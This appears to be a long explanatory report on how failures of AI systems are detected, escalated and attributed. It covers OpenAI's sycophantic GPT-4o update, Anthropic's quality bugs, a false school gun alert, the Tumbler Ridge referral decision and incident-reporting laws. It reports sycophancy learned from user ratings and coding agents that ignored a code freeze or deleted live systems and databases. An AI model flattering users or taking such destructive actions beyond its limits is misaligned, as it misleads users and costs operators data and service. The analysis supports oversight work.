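Automatic metrics are fast, but they detect only what someone thought to measure. Bajaj cites a study by Pandey in which a system's accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% over five rounds of testing, while the variety of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. Monitors can also raise false alarms, which made up 11.0% of their reports about Microsoft's AI services and 3.8% of those about its other services. Even so, Chen and colleagues found that engineers resolved incidents faster when a monitor had reported them. An automatic alert often identifies the failing service and links to instructions for fixing it, whereas a customer may know only that the answers have got worse. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are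 becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that monitoring based on models' visible reasoning is becoming less dependable.

An audit can fail completely if the auditor assumes the system's own records are accurate. Bajaj gives the example of Horizon, an accounting system that the UK Post Office used from 1999. Faults in Horizon made it report false shortfalls. Auditors accepted these as real, which led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran local post offices. Horizon was ordinary accounting software, but a model's own summaries could mislead the agency's auditor in the same way.

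Users can often compare an output with facts that the organisation lacks. How soon they complain depends on what they know and how much they have at stake. The lawyers who found false quotations in Judge Neals's opinion could look up the cited cases and had a client to defend, yet they did not write to the court until 22 days after it published the opinion. Most benefit claimants have neither legal training nor a copy of the rules.

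Computer security has better figures on how often outsiders notice first. In the break-ins that Mandiant investigated in 2025, the victims' own staff found the first evidence 52% of the time, an outside organisation told them 34% of the time, and the attackers told them 14% of the time. The median intruder had been inside for 14 days when discovered. For espionage the median was 122 days, probably because spies, unlike blackmailers, have no reason to announce themselves. A faulty AI system doesn't announce itself either, although in most cases it isn't trying to hide. The owner of an AI system can also find out later than the victim. According to a Reuters report carried by CTech, an Israeli technology news site, OpenAI took several days longer than Hugging Face to realise that an OpenAI agent was behind a break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI said the reporting contained inaccuracies.

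### OpenAI's flattering update, April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it was clear by Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

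Three days is a short detection time, but the first signal came before the release, when some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because its automated tests looked good and the update did well in an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured it.

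OpenAI's A/B tests were badly suited to reveal the fault because they use users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had also been part of the update's training. A model that had learned to flatter people for a thumbs-up would tend to do well in such a test. In its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

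The testers' doubt is easier to take seriously in hindsight. OpenAI does not report how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out well, and if it stopped every release over a vague doubt, it might release very little. But it could have followed up this doubt with a small test. For example, the testers could have written a few dozen prompts in which the user was plainly wrong, and counted how often the old and new versions agreed with the user.

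OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and would let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results were good. It also planned to try some updates early with volunteers. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it promised to announce such changes in future. That should make complaints more useful, since users who know about a change can say whether their problem began with it.

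### Anthropic's three bugs, August 2025

OpenAI's update reached everyone within two days, but a fault that affects only a few requests is harder to find. On 5 August 2025, Anthropic's systems began sending some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for much longer texts, which made the answers worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, this initially affected about 0.8% of the model's requests.

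Two more faults followed on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious mistakes into computer code. The other sometimes made the software ignore the most probable next word. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

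The first signal was complaints in early August, which Anthropic found hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. It corrected the routing on 4 September, but the correction did not reach all of its own platforms until 16 September. It reversed the changes behind the other faults between 2 and 12 September. Anthropic declared the incident over on 17 September in *Model output quality* (2025), a page of public status updates.

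Anthropic's tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, so they could not always examine the answers users complained about. The three faults caused different symptoms on different platforms, which made the reports look random. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's traffic change.

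The fault also affected people unevenly, which the 0.8% average does not show. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's next messages were likely to go there too, so some people had a series of poor answers while most saw nothing wrong. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

An organisation can sometimes detect a bad output more easily by checking the steps that produced it than by reading it. An auditor who read 373 random Sonnet 4 answers in early August would have had a 95% chance of seeing one affected by the routing fault, but might have taken it for an ordinary mediocre answer. Software that compared the length of each request with the type of server it reached could probably have found the fault.

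Anthropic said it had developed more sensitive tests and would run quality tests continuously on its live systems. It also added a check for unexpected characters and planned tools to help engineers investigate complaints without sacrificing users' privacy.

### Claude Code, spring 2026

Anthropic had a similar problem about seven months later. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a new wave of complaints to three changes in its coding agent:

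- On 4 March 2026, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering, because long waits made the program seem frozen. It reversed the change on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it released an update that was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so the model lost track of why it had done things. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
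- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the model's code worse. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but they were again hard to distinguish from normal variation. Neither its tests nor its staff's own use of the product reproduced the problems at first. The bug in the second change had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of testing. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Engineers needed more than a week of investigation to find and confirm the cause.

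The third change had gone through several weeks of internal testing without any sign of harm. When Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, one showed a 3% drop in performance, and the company removed the instruction. In Bajaj's terms, the blindness was incidental, because a test that could reveal the problem was available but Anthropic had not run it before the release.

The reduction in reasoning was a different kind of failure. Anthropic made the change deliberately and told users about it in the program, and its tests had shown slightly worse performance, but it misjudged how much users would mind. Customers' complaints corrected that judgement after 34 days, which better monitoring of the model would not have done.

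The delay damaged customers' trust. Fortune (2026) reported that several users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and that some felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints. Customers who think a company ignores their reports may stop sending them, which would make the next fault harder to detect.

The improvements Anthropic promised in 2025 may have helped a little. This time it could immediately confirm that the underlying model service was working properly, which narrowed the search. But testing that service could not detect faults in the program built on top of it. Anthropic has since decided that more of its staff will use the same version of Claude Code as its customers, and that it will run a broad set of tests on every change to the program's standing instructions. It will also give any change that might make the model less capable a longer trial period and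 release it gradually.

Gradual release is most useful for detection if the organisation compares people who have the new version with people who do not. Suppose the benefits agency gives a new version of its drafting tool to half its offices, and each half sends 4,000 letters in a week. Complaints normally follow 1% of letters. If the offices with the old version receive 40 complaints and those with the new one receive 80, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. A manager who saw only the total would see 120 complaints instead of the usual 80, and could attribute the rise to a bad week or a rule change. The comparison still depends on claimants complaining, so an auditor should also read equal samples of letters from both groups.

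## Who is told of a failure, when, and who can act

On 24 March the benefits agency's complaints clerk knew that letters were going out with an old rate, but could not stop them without escalating the case. The manager who could switch off the drafting tool did not hear of the problem until 26 March. If 300 letters a day contained the old rate, the two-day delay added 600 of them.

An escalation starts with a trigger, such as a clerk noticing the same wrong rate in several letters. The referral threshold is the level of evidence or risk at which the clerk must pass the case on. Clerks will wait for weeks if the agency demands proof, but managers will soon stop reading the reports if clerks have to report anything odd. The route is how the message travels. Even when a clerk follows the procedure by writing to a shared mailbox on a Friday afternoon, perhaps nobody will open it until Monday.

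The message also needs to reach someone with the authority to act, preferably a named person with a deputy. A manager who must ask the software supplier to switch off the tool can only pass the message on.

The last part is a closing message to everyone who got the alarm, saying how the matter ended. The people who should send it can easily forget, because they have already solved the problem. Suppose the manager warns all forty local offices about the old rates, replaces the table that evening and tells only the clerk that it is fixed. Caseworkers in the other offices may keep adjusting amounts by hand for another week, which would now make correct amounts wrong.

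### A cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County

Omnilert, a company in Virginia, sells software that searches security camera footage for objects that look like guns. The public schools of Baltimore County, Maryland, have used it since 2023. On the evening of 20 October 2025 the software raised an alert about a 16-year-old, Taki Allen, who was waiting with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice and had been eating Doritos. Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline:

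| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert issues an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two school safety officials and a safety facilitator with the county police review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives |

Allen told WMAR that about eight police cars came and officers got out with their guns pointed at him (*State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*). According to the lawsuit he and three friends later filed, the officers ordered all four to their knees, handcuffed and searched them, and found no gun.

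The human check on the software worked. Three people looked at the picture and rejected it within two minutes, but the police still arrived 17 minutes after that. Under the school system's procedure, only its safety department decides whether to call the police. Other staff, including principals, receive alerts and cancellations "for awareness purposes". But a principal who has a picture of a possible gun and an officer's phone number can also reach the police through that officer, and the cancellation had closed only the official route.

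Maryland's Inspector General for Education reported on its investigation in November 2025. According to The Baltimore Banner, the principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general thought that someone zooming in on a phone screen could overlook the separate text that cancelled the alert. The principal also tried to reach the safety staff and noticed the cancellation only after speaking to the police, who by then had cleared the school grounds.

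When a cancellation is sent as a new message, people may notice the alarm and miss the cancellation. Changing the alarm itself would be safer, so that anyone who opened the old link after 7:06 saw the word "cancelled" across the picture. The inspector general similarly recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format.

The alarm had also become more definite on its way to the police. It began as a picture awaiting review, and by the time the first officer arrived it was a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. If the dispatcher told the officers only that, they had no reason to suspect that the report came from a camera or that three people had already dismissed it.

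Fifteen people had received the original notification, ten of them in the police department, and someone working with the police had helped cancel it. So the department had the information its officers needed, but not where a dispatcher or an officer on the way to the school would see it. Adding more recipients would probably not have helped, since each extra recipient could miss the cancellation and act on the alarm. The inspector general recommended that the school system review how many people receive alerts.

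Investigators also could not confirm that administrators had received the in-person training the school system described, because nobody produced attendance logs. They found no evidence that the software discriminated by race, a finding Allen's grandfather still disputes. They concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand and not to the bag, but a company spokesperson said the lighting on the bag was to blame. The inspector general warned that the school system loses control of an alert once the police are involved, WMAR reported.

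The school system accepted the recommendations, which included training senior staff and police twice a year. It has retrained its administrators and told them to take concerns directly to the executive director of school safety or the executive director of schools. This may help, but the next principal will also see a frightening picture in the evening and may also fail to reach the safety staff.

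A check at the police end looks more dependable, because both routes pass through it. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert Litigation* proposes that cancellations enter the police dispatch system automatically, and that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending anyone. The group represents the four students, but the proposal makes sense whoever wins the case. The group also proposes that designated reviewers agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. That rule would need an exception for new evidence, so that a principal who sees a gun through the office window can call the police at once. The principal at Kenwood had only the picture that the reviewers had already rejected.

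Making the software less sensitive could have caused the school system to miss a real gun. In *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company*, NewsChannel 5 reports on a lawsuit over a January 2025 shooting in Nashville, in which a student killed a 16-year-old girl and then himself. A wounded student alleges that Omnilert's system failed to detect the handgun before the first shot.

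The Kenwood students sued Omnilert, the county, its board of education and individual officials on 17 November 2026. They allege that the police stopped and searched them unlawfully, that the schools lacked adequate procedures and that Omnilert was negligent. They want damages and an order barring the county from using such systems until it has proper procedures for verifying alerts, passing on cancellations and training staff. They also allege that Omnilert's reviewers looked at the image and let it through. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) likewise describes a review by the company's monitoring staff before an alert reaches a school.

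Griffith (2026) reports in *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* that the complaint accuses the schools of having "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". That is hard to reconcile with a procedure that cancelled this alert in two minutes. The narrower claim that nobody had made sure a cancellation would stop a police response fits the timeline much better.

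### How likely a danger must be before someone refers it

Suppose a reviewer has to decide whether to report a possible danger to the police. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, *B* the net benefit of a correct referral and *C* the cost of a false one. Then

expected gain from referring = *p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *C*

The reviewer should refer if the gain is above zero, so if *pB* is greater than *C* − *pC*. Adding *pC* to both sides and dividing by *B* + *C* gives the threshold:

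refer when *p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

If a correct referral does as much good as a false one does harm, the reviewer should refer when the probability of danger is above 50%. If a correct referral does nine times as much good as a false one does harm, the threshold falls to 10%, and at 99 times it falls to 1%. A reviewer who waits to be fairly sure therefore makes a mistake when the danger could do great harm and a false alarm would do little.

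*B* has to allow for the chance that the recipient can act on the warning. If preventing an attack is worth 1,000 times as much as avoiding a false referral, but police would prevent only one attack in ten after a warning, *B* is about 100 times *C* and the threshold rises from 0.1% to 1%. If police could do nothing with the warning, there would be no reason to send it.

The threshold for passing on a case also depends on who receives it. The benefits agency's software for finding threats against staff raised about 9.5 true alerts and 100 false ones, so a flagged letter has an 8.7% chance of being a real threat. Suppose it costs £5 for the security officer to read a letter, and finding a real threat saves £1,000. The threshold is 0.5%, so the officer should read every flagged letter. Now suppose that a needless police visit does £2,000 of harm to a claimant and a justified one prevents £20,000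 of harm. The threshold for the police is 9.1%, just above the 8.7%, so the agency should not send flagged letters straight to them. If the officer reads the letters and keeps 15, nine of them real threats, the agency should report all 15 to the police.

Fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts in Baltimore County's public schools since 2023 had required a call to the police. A principal who knew only that the software had raised an alert could still defend calling them, since a gun in a school might easily justify a hundred false alarms. But the formula compares only two choices, referring and doing nothing. The principal at Kenwood had a third choice, to find out whether the alert was still active. When a check takes little effort and the danger allows time for it, the person deciding should usually make the check first.

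Nobody can measure *B* and *C* precisely. Possible victims receive most of the benefit of a referral, while much of the harm falls on innocent suspects. *C* also rises with volume, because police who receive many groundless reports will respond to each one more slowly. So the formula cannot settle what a threshold should be, but people who use it have to state what they are willing to accept. Someone who wants to refer at 1%, for instance, is accepting 99 needless referrals for each justified one among the cases that only just qualify.

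### The account OpenAI banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), the victims were her mother, her stepbrother, an educational assistant and five schoolchildren aged 11 to 13. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

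O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. An automated system flagged the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to law enforcement. They found a violation, but not the "credible and imminent planning" that the company then required for a referral.

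OpenAI had relaxed its criteria some months before the letter, with advice from mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. The new criteria allow for the possibility that someone poses an imminent risk without ever discussing the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT. Mental health and behavioural experts also help to assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that if OpenAI discovered the account today, it would refer it under the new protocol.

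The new criteria seem better, because few attackers would type out a complete plan, and a rule that requires one will miss most of those who don't. OpenAI's assurance about this account is harder to judge, because the company gave it after the shooting, when everyone knew what the user had done. A fairer test would mix the June conversations with those of other banned users and give them to reviewers who did not know the outcome. Global News reports in *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* that it asked the company exactly when it had changed the criteria and got no answer.

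The ban also gave less protection than it appeared to. After the police released the attacker's name, OpenAI found that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. A ban without a referral relies heavily on that system. If the system fails, the company loses track of someone it considered dangerous, and nobody else knows to look for them.

British Columbia gives a different account of the decision in June. The province sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a federal court in San Francisco on 21 September 2026. It alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended a referral to the RCMP, Canada's federal police, and that the company's leaders refused. The province's sources for the recommendation include the Wall Street Journal and whistleblowers. It wrote in its complaint, "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy"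 (quoted in Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). It wants damages and a court order that would change how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI called the shooting an "unspeakable tragedy" and said it was committed to working with governments and law enforcement. It has asked the court to dismiss dozens of related claims by victims and families, arguing that courts in British Columbia should hear them. Altman had apologised to the town in April, saying he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", as Futurism reported in *Too Little, Too Late*.

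The remedy depends on which account is right. If OpenAI's is, reviewers applied a threshold that was too high, and the natural response is to lower it. If the province's is, reviewers had already seen the danger but lacked the authority to report it. A lower threshold would then help only if senior managers could no longer overrule it so easily, for instance because they had to record their reasons or because reviewers could contact the police themselves. O'Leary's letter describes the criteria in some detail but does not identify who makes the final decision.

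It is also unclear whether one telephone call would have been enough. It might have saved eight lives, or it might have led only to a short visit. The police would have had a warning eight months before the attack about a person who might not have committed any crime. Their options would have depended on what was in the conversations, which OpenAI has refused to give to the province.

### The case against a low threshold

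Canadian ministers threatened to legislate, and British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called for a national minimum standard for reporting, arguing that companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds". Canadian privacy law does not require companies to tell the police about illegal or troubling behaviour.

Several experts urged caution in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. Michael Geist, who specialises in internet and privacy law at the University of Ottawa, said few people would want Google to monitor and report on their emails, and he saw no significant difference between emails and chatbots. From what he had heard, OpenAI's high standard for referrals sounded "quite reasonable". The sociologist Mike Zajko warned that ChatGPT receives a vast amount of material that might suggest harm, and that police lack the expertise to evaluate much of it, including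 messages from people with mental health problems. Sharon Polsky, of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, asked how far the state should compel private companies to work for it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in 500 users whom OpenAI bans for violent talk would go on to attack someone, and that the police, if warned, would prevent one in five of those attacks. OpenAI would then have to report 2,500 people to prevent one attack, and 2,495 of them would never have hurt anyone. Many people would accept that to save eight lives. But the 2,495 would include teenagers showing off, novelists and people who had confided a violent thought because it frightened them. A police visit can also be dangerous, as the four students at Kenwood learned. If reporting made people stop confiding such thoughts to ChatGPT, it could no longer encourage them to get help, and OpenAI would have fewer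 warnings to act on.

Geist's comparison with email is less persuasive for this account. OpenAI's staff had already read the conversations and judged them bad enough for a ban, so they only had to decide whether to tell anyone else. Still, a legal duty to report would change how much companies read. A company liable for every warning it missed would have good reason to scan more conversations, keep them longer and refer anything doubtful, since the harm from false alarms would fall on strangers.

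OpenAI tries to limit the damage by escalating in stages. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), software flags conversations, trained staff read them in context, and a small number go on to a deeper investigation that uses structured risk criteria. The company notifies law enforcement when it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. This follows the threshold rule's logic, because review by another employee harms the user much less than a police visit does.

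OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 and said they were making "a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not disclose the countries involved, the number of arrests or a figure for any earlier quarter. To judge whether its referral threshold is too high or too low, OpenAI would also need to know how many referrals the police found groundless, and how many of the users it banned but did not refer later became violent. The second number, which would reveal any case like Tumbler Ridge, is harder to get.

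One case behind the claim shows how much can depend on a referral. OpenAI gave the FBI information about a farmer in Brazil accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers, and the FBI passed it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him in August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He may have been about to commit murder. His lawyer denies his guilt and says that OpenAI handed over only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If they were missing, investigators had to judge his words without context that might have made them look worse or more innocent.

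The route in that case had at least two stops before it reached Brazilian police. OpenAI has promised direct contacts with Canadian law enforcement, which should save time where the danger is imminent. The route for reporting child exploitation is better established. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for these cases, in the first half of 2026, around 300 times the rate of its referrals over violence. US law requires companies to report apparent child abuse material, and one organisation receives the reports. Recognising an illegal image is also much easier than predicting an attack, so a similar duty for violent conversations would produce many more doubtful cases.

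Waiting for the police to ask is a poor alternative. OpenAI will give a government user data without the usual legal process if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. But governments made only 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, and police can ask only about people who have already come to their attention.

Geist and Eby disagree about thresholds, but publishing better figures would help both their causes. OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but it has not committed to including the number of referrals by country or how they turned out.

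### What Cruise told the regulators

A company can contact the right people promptly and still leave out what they need to know. On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

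Cruise staff met state and federal regulators the next day, when many people in the company already knew about the dragging. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for Cruise and General Motors, the staff planned to rely on a video of the crash to show what happened and did not mention the dragging aloud. Internet problems probably kept some regulators from seeing the video clearly. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, also left out the dragging.

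The omission hid the fact that mattered most for other people's safety. The car dragged the pedestrian because its software made it pull over after the crash, and other cars with the same software might do the same. A regulator who knew only about the first collision, which a human driver had caused, could reasonably have let Cruise's cars keep running. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, three weeks after the crash. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the following month.

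Staff who escalate a case should therefore state the worst known fact near the start of the message itself, not leave it to an attachment. This also applies inside an organisation. If the benefits clerk sends the manager forty letters with the subject line "possible rates issue", the manager may not open them until the next day.

### Duties to report to governments

Several laws now set a threshold, a recipient and a deadline for reporting AI incidents. Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act applies to serious incidents with high-risk systems, such as those used to decide who gets public benefits. An incident is serious if it leads to death, serious harm to someone's health, serious damage to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The system's provider must tell the national authority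 as soon as it has established a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one.

The provider has at most 15 days to report the incident after learning of it, ten days for a death, and two for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach. The provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later, which is sensible because causes often take longer to find than harms. The EU has moved to postpone its main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 in some cases and August 2028 in others, so probably few providers are sending these reports yet.

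US state laws focus on the companies that build the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour reporting limit for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar law in Illinois takes effect at the same time. It will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

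These deadlines start only when the company knows of the incident. If a fault goes unnoticed for 50 days and the company then takes the full 15 days to report it, the regulator hears of it on day 65. A strict deadline can also discourage a company from looking for faults, unless someone else is likely to find them first.

The reporting thresholds matter more than the deadlines. California's definition covers events such as a model escaping its developer's control and injuring someone, or harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Neither Van Rootselaar's conversations nor the false alert at Kenwood would have qualified. Article 73 is broader but applies only to actual harm, so the benefits agency would not have to report a payment ten times too large that a caseworker stopped in time.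 This leaves out near misses, which are usually more common than disasters.

Company filings do not supply the missing information. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) analysed over 30,000 annual filings by more than 7,000 US-listed companies, and found that the share mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. Many of the statements were generic or gave few details of what the company was doing about the risk. Filings mention actual incidents much less often. Researchers who looked for 307 AI incidents in company filings found only 4 named.

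This does not prove that companies broke the rules. They must tell investors only what is material, meaning important enough to affect a decision to buy or sell shares, and an incident can be a disaster for one family without affecting a large company's profits. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, want the US Securities and Exchange Commission to define which AI incidents are material, as part of an approach modelled on its 2023 rule for cyberattacks. Their examples include systematic model failures and major service outages. A definition would make it harder for companies to stay silent about large failures, but investors are the wrong people to receive most warnings because they cannot repair a model or protect the people it affects.

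A national incident database would have more suitable readers. The Future Society, an AI governance group, wants one for the United States like those for aviation incidents and faulty medical devices, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). It would let companies report failures and alert the government to new threats. If it accepted near misses, a school system could learn about another district's false alarms before it had one of its own. The database would also need closing messages, so that a report later found to be mistaken did not stay on file as a warning.

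## Deciding whether the process or the model failed, and who is answerable

An incident database would be more useful if each entry recorded a cause, but people often disagree about whether to blame the model or the process around it. The argument for blaming the process is that the same model does different amounts of harm in different workflows, and that a feasible change to the workflow in a given incident would have prevented the harm. If both are true, the workflow was a cause of the harm.

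Experiments support the first premise. For example, teams of AI agents wrote programs that missed many more sepsis cases than programs a single agent wrote with the same model. These results are averages, so they cannot show that the workflow mattered in a particular incident. That depends on the second premise, which an investigator has to establish case by case.

Finding a process failure also does not rule out a model failure. Lawyers call something a "but-for" cause if the harm would not have happened without it, and most harms have several. Suppose the benefits agency's model misreads a rule, and a caseworker approves the letter because the rule is not on the screen. Either a correct reading of the rule or a screen that showed it would have prevented the harm, so the model's error and the process failure are both but-for causes.

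### Changing one thing at a time

The process and the model can both be at fault, so an investigator can ask about each separately. Would a different model have prevented the harm with the same process? Would a different process have prevented it with the same model? The table gives an example from the benefits agency for each combination of answers.

| | A process change would have prevented it | No feasible process change would have |
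|---|---|---|
| **A better model would have prevented it** | The model misreads a rule that the caseworker could have checked | The online assistant makes a rare mistake that no affordable check would find in time |
| **No feasible model would have** | A correct letter goes out after the rates have changed | A forged payslip deceives the model and every reasonable check |

The better model also has to be one that the developer could have built, or the organisation could have bought, at the time. A perfect model would prevent almost any harm that involves a wrong output, so comparing real models with a perfect one would make nearly all of those harms count as model failures.

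Four incidents from earlier sections give these answers:

| Incident | Change only the model | Change only the process |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan's MiDAS | Software that required weekly wages before accusing anyone would have made far fewer false findings | Asking claimants before stopping their benefits would have prevented most of the damage |
| Replit | An agent that obeyed the code freeze would have left the data alone | A separate development database would have protected the live data |
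| Austin school bus | Software that recognised the signals reliably would not have needed to ask | A second remote assistant might have corrected the wrong answer |
| Kenwood High School | Software that ignored the student's hand and snack would have raised no alert | Checking the alert's status would have stopped the police response |

In each case, either change would probably have been enough, although investigators have not yet established why the assistant in the Austin case answered wrongly. It can also be unclear whether a fault belongs to the model or the process. Michigan's agency had averaged people's wages over a quarter, so the missing weekly figures could equally count as a process fault.

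The test therefore rarely identifies a single culprit, but it shows what each party could fix. Replit could separate the databases within days, which would also protect customers from careless employees. But a separate database would not stop an agent from sending an email it had been told not to send, so the developer still has reason to improve the model.

### The problem of hindsight

Once people know how an accident happened, they can nearly always think of a step that would have stopped it. On that basis, nearly every failure is a process failure, and the term means very little. People are also poor judges of what they could have foreseen. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. Those who were told how the war ended rated that ending as more likely than did those who weren't told.

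To prevent this, a change should count as feasible only if the organisation had reason to consider it beforehand and its benefits would have outweighed its drawbacks across all the cases it affected, including those where nothing went wrong.

Suppose that once a month the benefits agency makes a mistaken payment that does £5,000 of harm. A second caseworker could have caught the latest one, but if a second check takes two minutes and staff cost £20 an hour, checking all 10,000 letters a day would cost about £133,000 a month. The agency was right not to do this. If only ten letters a day propose unusually large payments, a second check on those would cost about £133 a month. Oversized payments are also an obvious risk, so the lack of this check is a process failure.

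An organisation might use the same reasoning to excuse itself by calling every safeguard it neglected too expensive, so it should count harm to other people as well as its own losses. A check that costs the agency £10,000 a month and saves claimants £50,000 is worth having, even if the agency never gets any of that money back.

Some changes pass the test easily because the organisation already makes them elsewhere. For example, when an agent deleted PocketOS's database, Railway already delayed deletions made on its website so that customers could undo them. It therefore knew the value of a delay without hindsight, though it may have had reasons not to apply one to deletions by software. In harder cases, an investigator could show experts descriptions of the workflow and of similar ones that had no accident, and ask which needed changing without telling them which one had the accident.

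### Amazon's coding tools

A company can also blame its process, or its staff, to protect a product. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that AI coding tools had played a part in at least two outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had let the tools make changes without oversight, and the tools reportedly had a human operator's permissions and no required review. In the more serious case, in December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro decided to delete and recreate a system that customers used. The Decoder reported that four people had told the newspaper this interrupted the service for 13 hours.

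Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the same could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand. Only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, had failed, and only in one of 39 regions. Amazon said it had received no customer inquiries about the failure. It called the claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false". Amazon also disclosed that it had made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

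Tighter permissions would have prevented the interruption, so Amazon is right that its access controls were a cause. But if the newspaper's sources are right, the agent could also have prevented the interruption by repairing the system without deleting it. The agent may have made a mistake even if a person could have made the same one by hand. "User error" is also an odd description of a problem that Amazon addressed by changing its review process.

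Amazon's shopping website had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, one of which kept customers from checking out for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an internal document that at first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents. According to the Financial Times, which saw both versions, someone removed the reference before the meeting to discuss the document. The deletion could have been an attempt to hide an embarrassing finding or a correction of a wrong one.

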